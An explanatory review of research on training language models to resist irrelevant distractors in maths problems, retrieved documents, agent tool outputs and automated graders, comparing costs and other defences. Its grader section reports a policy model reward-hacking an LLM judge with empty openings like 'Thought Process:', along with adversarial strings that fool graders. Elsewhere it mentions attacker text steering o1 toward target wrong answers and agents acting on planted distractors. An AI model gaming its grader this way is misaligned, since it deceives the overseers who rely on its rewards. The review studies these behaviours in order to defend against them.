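On MATH-Perturb's altered competition problems, a model that overlooks the change gets the wrong answer. After Seirênes training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 79.1% on the hard version and from 93.9% to 97.4% on the simple one. The model evidently didn't become careless about conditions in general. But the altered conditions are central to these problems and don't look irrelevant, so the benchmark only partly tests whether the model ignores too much.

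The Amazon experiment carries a similar risk because its models learned to ignore a second task in the prompt, and a user may want both tasks done. Their clean scores on IFEval, where prompts often contain several instructions, changed by between −1.2 and +1.8 points, so they still followed instructions in general. A stricter test would have a user ask the model to solve an arithmetic problem and then grade an essay, in wording close to the training distractors.

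The reported results of these three experiments don't include a test of a trained model on problems where a fact or request looks irrelevant but matters. The paired problems described earlier, in which a new question makes the distractor relevant, would be such a test, as would the two versions of the bear problem.

### Longer answers

Training can also make ordinary answers more expensive. These are the average numbers of tokens per answer in the Amazon experiment, on clean prompts, before and after SFT and DPO:

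| Model | Exam questions | Maths | Instructions | Tool use | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1,790 → 1,784 | 4,480 → 3,346 | 1,860 → 4,133 | 402 → 498 | 643 → 840 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1,095 → 1,793 | 4,356 → 3,560 | 2,781 → 4,081 | 391 → 533 | 705 → 708 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2,183 → 10,819 | 3,988 → 13,071 | 5,009 → 14,832 | 1,434 → 2,586 | 2,798 → 6,066 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 1,585 → 2,772 | 4,064 → 4,300 | 2,110 → 8,273 | 347 → 1,878 | 417 → 3,889 |

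After training, both Qwen models wrote shorter answers to maths problems, but most other answers became longer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning used about five times as many tokens on exam questions, while its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. DeepSeek-Llama-8B used more than nine times as many for grading and was no more accurate.

The training responses probably caused much of the extra length. Zhang and colleagues generated them with other reasoning models and set a minimum length of 500 tokens. A model trained on these responses has no examples of short answers, which would explain why DeepSeek-Llama-8B's answers of 350 to 420 tokens grew the most. If so, a developer could avoid the extra length by including short responses.

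### When is the training worth its cost?

Let $c$ be the loss on clean inputs and $g$ the gain under distractors, both in percentage points, and let $q$ be the share of inputs that contain distractors. Training raises overall accuracy if $qg > (1-q)c$, which means

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If training lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on clean inputs and raises it by 20 on inputs with distractors, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 2/22, or about 9%, of inputs contain distractors. At that break-even rate, about 91 of every 1,000 inputs contain distractors, and the model would solve about 18 more of those and about 18 fewer of the other 909.

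The same calculation for the Amazon experiment gives very different results for different models and tasks:

| Model and test | Clean loss (points) | Gain under distractors (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, exam questions | 1.9 | 53.3 | 3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, tool use | 2.2 | 19.6 | 10% |
| Qwen-3-4B, tool use | 2.8 | 15.3 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, tool use | 1.0 | 2.7 | 27% |
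| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, tool use | 4.0 | 3.4 | 54% |

The training is much harder to justify when triggers are weak. The strongest CatAttack phrase raised R1's error rate by about 1.5 points, so even a perfect defence could gain no more than that. If the training lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 2 points, more than 57% of inputs would have to contain the phrase for overall accuracy to improve. If it lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, the share would still have to exceed 25%.

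The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that $q$ is fixed. These assumptions suit cases where irrelevant text gets into problems by accident. An attacker can raise $q$ and will choose the inputs where a mistake does the most damage. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the gain from training counts ten times as much, and the break-even share in the first example falls from 9% to 1%.

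A developer also has to know the clean loss fairly precisely. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 problems per model if the two models are tested on separate samples. Anantheswaran and colleagues had about 80 simple clean problems, so one model's apparent loss of 3.75 points amounts to three problems. If the gain is 20 points and the developer knows only that the loss is between 0 and 4 points, the break-even share could be anywhere from 0 to 17%.

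## Does the training work for retrieved documents and automated graders?

The training can work in both settings, but less reliably than the headline results suggest. Training on a thousand questions or fewer made some models resist irrelevant documents, but fine-tuning on noisier and more varied data made three reasoning models much worse at using documents. Automated graders learned to reject empty answers almost every time without getting worse at ordinary grading, but another grader, trained more narrowly, resisted only the strings it had trained on.

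### Related passages and random ones

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses them to answer. The search is imperfect, so some passages don't contain the answer.

Elsa's problem contains every fact the model needs, but a model with retrieved passages can also answer from memory. If it ignored every passage, no distractor could harm it, but retrieving them would be pointless. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that relevant passages should improve the answers and irrelevant ones shouldn't make them worse.

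One of their questions was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Meta's Llama 2 13B correctly answered Steve Burton without a passage, but got the question wrong when given one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper. This passage is useless but contains a plausible wrong answer, which a random passage rarely does. When low-ranked search results caused an error on such factual questions, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages. Unrelated text can therefore also cause errors without supplying the wrong answer, as the remark about cats did.

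Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to do so:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

For example, one question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage describing the popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.0 on Falcon-3-3B, a small open model. The model answered with that film, even though another passage in the prompt named the right one. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films scored 0.34 and did not mislead the model.

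The score also counts cases where the model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, which has nothing to do with the passage, but it still predicts drops in accuracy. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven models a passage containing the answer and then added an irrelevant one. Irrelevant passages scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. In school maths problems, irrelevant sentences also do the most harm when they are on topic.

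Improving the search by adding a second model to re-rank the results made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting, presumably because a passage that two systems wrongly rank highly is more likely to mislead the model as well. The same passages also tended to distract different models, so a trainer could probably use one model to find distracting passages for another. The invented words of Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, by contrast, affected different questions in different models.

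### Training on a mixture of passages

Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B separately on three question sets, one with 1,000 simple questions and two with about 400 to 500 multi-step questions each. At each step, the training prompt contained the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The target was always the correct answer or next step.

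They compared this with one copy trained without passages and another trained only with top results. These are the average scores over the three sets of questions, each from three training runs:

| Training | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 48.7 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top results only | – | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Mixture | – | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

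When given a random passage, the copy trained on the mixture did almost as well as the copy trained without passages did with none. Training on the mixture also didn't hurt performance when the passage was good. But when the passage was low-ranked, the copy trained on the mixture did barely better than the one trained only on top results, and low-ranked passages are closer than random ones to what a real search returns by mistake.

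The training also had less damage to repair than it first appears. Before fine-tuning, random passages lowered the model's average score from 42.4 to 30.7 when the worked examples in the prompt also contained passages, but only to 37.9 when they didn't. Examples with passages seem to have led the model to rely on whatever passage it received. After fine-tuning without any passages, random passages lowered the score by just 2.7 points, so the irrelevant passages in the training mixture account only for removing most of that 2.7-point drop.

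Yoran and colleagues also trained on two of the question sets together and tested on two others. On Bamboogle, a set of about 120 multi-step questions, the copy trained on the mixture scored 43.6 with random passages, against 29.8 for the copy trained without passages. On a set of 286 estimation problems, the scores were 27.6 and 25.3. The protection carried over to Bamboogle, but the difference on the estimation problems is too small to mean much.

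### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training data. For 800 questions, they collected irrelevant passages from several search methods and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others, including some that discuss a hypothetical situation, deny a wrong answer or offer one as a guess. Each training prompt had five passages. Half of the prompts had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones available, and the other half had five distracting passages. The target was always the correct answer.

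The comparison copies trained on the top five results of an ordinary search. The tests covered four sets of questions, three of which supplied no training data, and mixed ordinary search results with highly distracting passages. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and training | Answer in a passage | Answer in no passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 60.2 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
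| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary results | 63.6 | 19.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, most distracting | 65.1 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 64.6 | 20.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary results | 70.7 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most distracting | 69.4 | 39.8 | 58.2 |

Most of the gain comes from questions the model has to answer from memory because none of the passages contains the answer. The most distracting sets gave far more practice at this, since half of their prompts had no relevant passage. The published scores imply that the share was only about a fifth for ordinary search results on the same kind of question. This extra practice, rather than the harder distractors, could explain much of the gain. A fair test would use the same share of prompts without a relevant passage in both kinds of training.

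Developers also may not want the model to answer from memory. A company that uses retrieval to keep answers tied to its own documents would rather have the model say that it found nothing. *ARMOR* (2026) treats knowing when to search as a separate skill and teaches it with training data that label each step of a question by whether the model can answer that step without a search.

On ordinary search results, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest passages did worse than the copy trained on ordinary results in all four sets of questions, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The largest loss was on Natural Questions, the source of the training data, where its accuracy was 51.8% compared with the copy's 54.9%. On the highly distracting sets of passages from the same source, it scored 47.6% compared with 39.1%. The harder training therefore raises overall accuracy on Natural Questions only if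 more than 3.1/(3.1 + 8.5), or 27%, of prompts are of the distracting kind. Such prompts made up a third of the test, which favours the harder training.

This agrees only partly with GSM-DC, where training on the hardest distractors also gave the best results on clean problems. However, difficulty in GSM-DC depends on the number of distractors, while here it depends on how tempting each passage is.

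### Rewarding the right evidence

When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on noisy examples, SFT harmed the model and reinforcement learning helped it. Their training also covers retrieval, since three of the eleven datasets in their benchmark pair questions with documents.

The Rationale-Aware Reward is a second reward used in reinforcement learning, alongside the usual reward for a correct final answer. Some training prompts contain a hint, a short encyclopedia-style text with useful background but not the answer. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information in a marked part of its response. A judge model compares this part with the real hint and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

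Training includes an extra evidence reward because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model found the right passage, remembered the fact or reached the answer despite following a distractor. Lee and colleagues report that the share of reasoning in which the model was distracted fell steadily during training with this reward.

The table shows accuracy under distractors on the retrieval questions alone. It uses ordinary averages, not the paper's harmonic means, over the three datasets and the three kinds of distractor (random documents, chat histories and look-alike passages):

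| Model | Untrained | Prompting | SFT | RL, answer reward | RL, answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 47.7 | 28.3 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.7 | 57.3 | 32.2 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

SFT lowered accuracy by 10 to 23 points. The answer reward alone made Qwen3-4B slightly worse on these questions, even though it raised the model's overall score. Adding the evidence reward more than reversed that drop but made little difference to the other two models. For Qwen3-30B, a prompt that helps the model find relevant text did nearly as well as either kind of reinforcement learning, although the paper concludes that prompting fails.

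For Qwen3-4B, the paper reports an overall gain of 55.4% with random documents, but the eleven scores in that row give a gain of about 25%. The model also looks much weaker at the start of training than in the benchmark results. With random documents, it solves 18.7% of the AIME problems before training and only 29% after reinforcement learning, against 60.0% in the benchmark results for what the paper describes as the same model. The training may have started from a different version, in which case some of the gain could come from recovering skills that the better version already had.

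SFT may have failed here, although it worked for Yoran and colleagues and Amiraz and colleagues, because the training and test tasks were different. Those two teams trained models to give short factual answers and tested them on similar questions. Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models on a broad mixture that included coding, science and conversation, then tested them on quite different tasks. Imitating a new style of response can disrupt a long chain of reasoning, while a short answer leaves less to disrupt. The quality of the imitated responses may also matter, as the contrast with the Amazon experiment suggested.

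The evidence reward also appears to help on prompts without distractors. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy on these clean prompts after training, as Zhang and colleagues did for Seirênes. Some of the improvement may come from general practice, because the training data included clean examples and the comparison did not include a copy of the model given the same training without distractors.

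### Agents that read tool outputs

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. It can carry a distractor from one step to the next. When Lee and colleagues gave models tools and a planning procedure, the models scored higher on clean tasks. When distractors were present, however, they scored lower than the same models without tools.

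More relevant distractors were also harder to resist in *No More, No Less* (2026), which tested command-line agents by placing distractors next to information they needed. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files and 50% of those written for the task itself. Many of the failing agents finished the main task but also acted on the distractor, so a test that checks only the final result would miss the failure.

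Training improved tool use in some models but not others. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0% with look-alike passages present, and reinforcement learning with the answer reward raised this to 23.1%. The same training lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 21.9% to 19.8%. Gains in tool use were also uneven in the Amazon experiment.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trains an agent in an environment that randomly makes tools fail, cuts their outputs short, inserts wrong information or adds unnecessary details, and adjusts the difficulty as the agent learns. Only the unnecessary details are clearly distractors. Failed or shortened outputs leave information out, so the agent has to learn to try again rather than to ignore something. A single score for "noise" could therefore improve even if the agent gets no better at resisting distractors.

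The distractor's position is easier to control. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces half of the retrieved documents with partly relevant and irrelevant ones and shuffles their order. This avoids the mistake in Jia and Liang's training data, where the distractor always came last.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Many developers use a language model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Lee and colleagues did. The grader is given the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. If it labels incorrect responses as correct, training teaches the model to produce them.

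In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as grader. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions, 94% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of such empty responses correct.

The team then tested ten responses with no content on five sets of questions. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution" and its equivalents in other languages. The *false-positive rate*, the share of these responses that a grader accepts, averaged 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer graders may do better.

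Despite its greater size, Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself, then compares its own solution, rather than the response, with the reference answer. The 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on school maths fell from 87.6% to zero when the prompt left out the question, which supports this explanation.

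These strings are at best a special kind of distractor, because each one is the whole response and the right verdict is always "no". The grading test in the Amazon experiment is more like the maths experiments, and distractor training greatly improved Qwen-3-8B on it.

To train a better grader, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one announces that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all of these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples for supervised fine-tuning. An existing grader, trained from the same model on the ordinary examples alone, serves as the control:

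| Grader (7 billion parameters) | Average false-positive rate (%) | Worst case (%) | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grader training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary examples and empty openings | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The agreement columns give Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They are needed because a grader that rejected every response would have a false-positive rate of zero. The retrained grader agreed with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary responses, and with people on 500, about as well as the control did. The extra training therefore did almost no harm to ordinary performance, as in most of the maths experiments.

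Ordinary grader training reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The empty openings removed most of what was left, and their benefit is clearest in the worst case.

#### Do retrained graders resist new strings?

None of the ten test strings was in the training data. The blank space and punctuation marks were arguably a new type of string as well, because the added training examples were all sentences. On the hardest set of questions, the false-positive rate fell from 11.5% with the control to 0.1% for a blank space, and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon. This resembles a small test in which one type of string is left out of training, and the result is more encouraging than the evidence on new types of distractor in maths. However, the grader's task is also easier, because it can reject any response that contains no answer, while no such rule identifies the irrelevant details in a maths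 problem.

Zhao and colleagues also searched a large collection of sentences for new strings similar to the old ones. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as an answer to half of the school maths problems. But they tried the new strings only on GPT-4o, so they never tested the retrained graders against an adaptive attack.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that one grader trained on a narrow set of strings stopped accepting them but still accepted 32% of strings from other families, about the same as before training. More varied training reduced this to 10%. Similarly, in Wang and Bansal's reading experiments, whether the protection generalized depended on the variety of the training distractors.

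How low must the rate be? *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a weakness matters only if the model in training stumbles on it. If the model writes $N$ responses per step, a share $p$ of them are empty openings, and the grader accepts a share $f$ of those, then the expected number of rewarded empty responses per step is

$$N \times p \times f$$

With 250 responses per step, $p$ = 4% and $f$ = 10%, this comes to one per step, or 300 over 300 steps. After about that many rewards, a model learned to exploit a grader that the researchers had deliberately built with a weakness. With the same $N$ and $p$, the average rates in the table would give about 380 rewarded empty responses before grader training, 33 after ordinary training and 3 after training with empty openings. These counts assume that $p$ stays at its starting value, but each reward makes the model more likely to write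 another empty response. Reinforcement learning is in effect an adaptive attack on the grader, and it will find the string with the highest acceptance rate if the model ever produces it.

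## How does this training compare with other defences?

Other defences also reduce the harm from distractors, and some work on models whose weights the user can't change. Taking the most common of 20 answers removed about two-thirds of the degradation on GSM-IC, but took 20 times as much compute to run. Longer reasoning helps against some attacks but makes some models more distractible. Two methods that train a model to write out the structure of a problem reduce degradation without adding distractors to the training data, though only in arithmetic.

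### Voting over several answers

In *self-consistency*, the model attempts a problem several times with some randomness, and a program returns the most common final answer. This works if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

Suppose a model gets Elsa's problem right in only 40% of attempts when the problem mentions Liz's peaches. If the wrong answers are all different, the right answer, 12, wins a vote over 20 attempts whenever it comes up at least twice, which happens more than 99.9% of the time. But if every wrong answer is 16, because the model adds the peaches, 12 wins the vote only about 19% of the time, so voting is less accurate than a single attempt.

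Shi and colleagues tried votes of 20 with four kinds of prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one attempt and for the vote:

| Prompt | No distractor | With a distractor | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, step by step | 95 → 96 | 72.4 → 88.1 | 22.6 → 7.9 |
| Worked example that lists sub-questions first | 94 → 99 | 77.5 → 93.4 | 16.5 → 5.6 |
| Worked example written as a program | 83 → 91 | 54.4 → 74.6 | 28.6 → 16.4 |
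| No worked example | 44 → 76 | 29.0 → 64.3 | 15.0 → 11.7 |

When the prompt had no worked example, voting helped almost as much on clean problems as on problems with a distractor, so it mostly corrected ordinary mistakes. With the other prompts, it helped much more when there was a distractor. Even the best combination solved every tested version of only 45 of the 100 problems. The right answer was nearly always among the 20 attempts, so most of the remaining errors occurred because a wrong answer got more votes.

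Voting across a model's answers may help less when the model uses reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

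Voting can also do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised two small models' average accuracy on 198 hard science problems by 3 to 4 points, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. These two experiments didn't use distractors. A distractor that suggests a particular answer, such as the question about 175, seems especially likely to make the wrong answers match.

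### Rewriting the problem first

A model can also remove the irrelevant text before it solves the problem. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) prompted Meta's Llama 2 70B to extract the useful part of the text, then prompted it again to answer from that part alone. In one problem, the correct answer was that Mary had 25 pieces of candy, but the text included an irrelevant sentence about Max having 1,000 more books than Mary. The model answered 328 from the full text and 25 from the text it had extracted.

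On GSM-IC, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% with on-topic distractors and by about 12 points with random ones. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy, although it had helped the OpenAI model that Shi and colleagues tested.

Rewriting worked better against suggested answers. Weston and Sukhbaatar added tentative opinions to 200 trivia questions, such as a user's guess that Johnny Depp plays in the band Dogstar (Keanu Reeves does). The opinions lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 62.8%, and rewriting brought it back up to 80.3%. When the model saw the original text next to the rewrite, accuracy reached only 74.5%.

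That last result points to a dilemma. If the original text stays in the prompt, it can still mislead the model, but if it is removed, the model can't recover a fact that the rewrite left out. In the toy shop problem, a rewrite that omitted the bears' weight would do no harm if each bear weighed one pound, but would lead to a wrong answer if each weighed two. A model trained against distractors can make the same mistake, but it still has the whole problem in its prompt and may correct itself.

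*Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) develops a related prompting method. It reports that only 3.8% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, contained an irrelevant condition, which gives a rough idea of how often a rewriting step could help. On the other 96%, the step uses extra computation and can only leave the problem unchanged or damage it.

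More elaborate methods have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested three systems that refine the prompt over several rounds, keep notes in an external memory or organise the context into a playbook. None noticeably improved accuracy when distractors were present. The systems removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes dropped text the model needed. They use a language model to clean the context, and distractors can mislead that model too.

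Rewriting prompts can also supply training data. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest fine-tuning a model on the original prompts, using the answers it gave to the rewritten prompts as targets. Like robust self-training, this needs no answer key, and the fine-tuned model would no longer need to rewrite prompts before answering.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini addition, multiplication and MATH problems. An attacker controlled part of each prompt and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled that part of the prompt with examples of such answers. Another used a language model that had up to 25 tries and learned from its failures.

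At any given strength of attack, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even without adversarial training for these tasks. But when the attacker's target was seven times the right answer, more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also didn't reliably help with harmful requests where it was unclear what the rules allowed.

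Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more inference-time computation also made smaller open models more robust. But when the models' intermediate reasoning was exposed, more computation consistently made them less robust.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used much easier questions. A typical one states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

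The R1 result does not clearly show that longer reasoning causes errors. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, but a confused attempt is likely to run long, so the distraction may have caused the length. When they set the amount of reasoning through the prompt instead, R1's accuracy did not fall as reasoning increased. Opus 4's accuracy still fell, which suggests that longer reasoning causes some of its errors.

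#### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is probably that the o1 prompt put the attacker's text between markers and told the model to ignore everything between them. Extra reasoning gave the model more chances to apply that instruction. The counting questions don't mark their distractors, so the model has to judge relevance for itself, and extra reasoning gives it more time to find a use for the irrelevant numbers. Gema and colleagues saw models try to use every piece of information in the prompt, much as the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested subtracted the small kiwis.

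The studies also count failures differently. In the OpenAI results, if the attacker wants 42 and the model answers 43, the attack counts as failed even though the answer is wrong, so these results don't measure accuracy under distractors. In the counting task, any answer other than 2 is an error.

Finally, counting two fruits takes no reasoning, so longer reasoning can add little. On GSM-IC, where each problem takes at least two steps, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy held up with longer reasoning. This result is more relevant to maths problems with an irrelevant sentence, and it gives no reason to shorten the reasoning. Putting the same markers around the distractors in the counting task would show how much of the disagreement comes from the markers.

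Longer reasoning also takes more compute. The reasoning models in *DAGGER* used about five times as many tokens as standard models and still lost 14 to 20 points to distractors. Distractors also lengthened Qwen 3 8B's answers, by 77% on one set of problems and 96% on the other. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more and scored lower as distractors became more similar to the question, but longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that, on image questions, reasoning models brought irrelevant visual details into their answers more often than their base models did, mostly in wrong answers.

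Training and longer reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, such as those lightly fine-tuned on attacked data. If this holds for distractors, extra reasoning would help an adversarially trained model more than one without that training.

### Teaching abstraction

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, train a model to solve problems in symbols. Elsa's problem becomes one in which Elsa has *in0* apples, Anna has *in1* more and Liz has *in2* peaches. The model lists the sub-questions (how many apples Anna has, then how many the two have together) and answers each by quoting the symbols it needs:

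$$\text{out0} = \text{in0} + \text{in1}, \qquad \text{out1} = \text{in0} + \text{out0}$$

A program then extracts the equations and solves them with the actual numbers. Liz's *in2* appears in neither equation, so it can't affect the answer.

Training consists of SFT on rewritten GSM8K solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, with no added distractors. One reward is for a correct final answer. The other measures how close the model's equations are to the reference:

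$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{d}{\ell}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the fewest symbol insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one set of equations into the other, and $\ell$ is the length of the longer set. The equations above have 11 symbols, counting one separator. A model that ended with in0 + in1 would answer 7 and get no reward for that answer. But with only one symbol wrong, it would still get 91% of the second reward.

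Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Plus, which adds a useless on-topic condition to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The comparisons include ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K and a version of AbstRaL without the sub-questions and quoting:

| Model | Method | No distractor (%) | With a distractor (%) | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Eight worked examples | 42.4 | 22.7 | 19.7 |
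| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| | AbstRaL | 46.7 | 36.5 | 10.2 |
| | AbstRaL, no sub-questions or quoting | 42.4 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Eight worked examples | 91.8 | 76.3 | 15.5 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 81.5 | 11.9 |
| | AbstRaL | 89.2 | 82.3 | 6.9 |
| | AbstRaL, no sub-questions or quoting | 88.6 | 66.8 | 21.8 |

The smaller model clearly benefits from AbstRaL. For the larger one, AbstRaL scores only 0.8 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning under distractors, or about ten problems, and 4.2 points lower without them. Its smaller drop in accuracy under distractors is therefore mostly due to its lower accuracy without them.

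The symbols also contribute less than the method's name suggests. Without the sub-questions and the quoting, the smaller model loses nearly all the protection, and the larger one does worse than with worked examples alone. The protection seems to come from deciding what to calculate before using the numbers. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who tested three prompts with worked examples and found that the one with sub-questions lost the fewest points.

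A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, picks out the quantities before the trained model starts, and this step could have removed the distractors. But accuracy under distractors fell by less than one percentage point when the trained models did this and the other supporting steps themselves.

### Turning problems into executable graphs

DAGGER's models turn the problem into a graph instead of writing an explanation. Each quantity is a node labelled as relevant or as a distractor. For Elsa's problem, the nodes would include Elsa's 5 apples, the difference of 2, Liz's 4 peaches (labelled a distractor), Anna's total and the final sum. A program starts at the final sum and works backwards through the quantities the sum depends on, so it never reaches the peaches.

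The researchers trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 3,000 graphs written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning on 3,000 questions. A graph earned half a point for a valid format, half a point for running without errors and one point for the right answer.

As the paper says, the models became robust without explicit training on distractor-augmented examples, but they did see some distractors in training. GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 0.21 quantities per training problem as distractors, or about 630 across the 3,000 graphs. The test problems had about 2.7 each. Removing the labels lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy under distractors after SFT from 65.4% to 60.4%, but barely changed its clean accuracy. DAGGER therefore shows that a little exposure to naturally occurring distractors can help a lot, but not that a model needs none.

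These are the results on two sets of Bengali word problems, with accuracy before and after the researchers added distractors:

| Model and method | MGSM (%) | MSVAMP (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, step by step | 76.8 → 54.3 | 72.3 → 48.7 | 599 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graphs, no training | 60.4 → 47.7 | 74.2 → 61.1 | 316 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graphs, trained | 78.4 → 64.0 | 78.8 → 66.8 | 359 |
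| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 88.0 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 66.9 | 3,128 |

Most of the resistance to distractors comes from the graph format. When Gemma wrote graphs, degradation was about 13 points on both sets before training, and 14.4 and 12.0 points after it. Training raised accuracy both with and without distractors. The paper doesn't include a copy of Gemma trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from extra practice at maths.

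The reasoning model was at least as accurate under distractors but used nearly nine times as many tokens. Its limit of 7,168 tokens per answer may have lowered its score. In one published example, Qwen 3 8B hit the limit without answering, but its main difficulty was a contradictory sentence in the Bengali translation of the original problem rather than the distractors.

The graph format needs a fairly capable model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma still lost 23 to 27 points after training. With a strong model, a prompt can be enough. GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% and 65.2% on the two sets with distractors when it wrote graphs, compared with 64.9% and 63.2% when it reasoned step by step. When it wrote ordinary programs, it scored only 56.0% and 49.6%, although about 95% of the programs ran, since a program can run without errors and still include a distractor in its calculation.

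Both AbstRaL and DAGGER depend on reducing a problem to equations. Neither has an obvious equivalent for retrieved documents or grading, where distractor training also applies.

### The defences side by side

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tried several defences on the same models and distractors. Here are ordinary averages over their eleven datasets and three kinds of distractor:

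| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Reinforcement learning, answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 33.4 | 35.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 52.6 | 54.3 |

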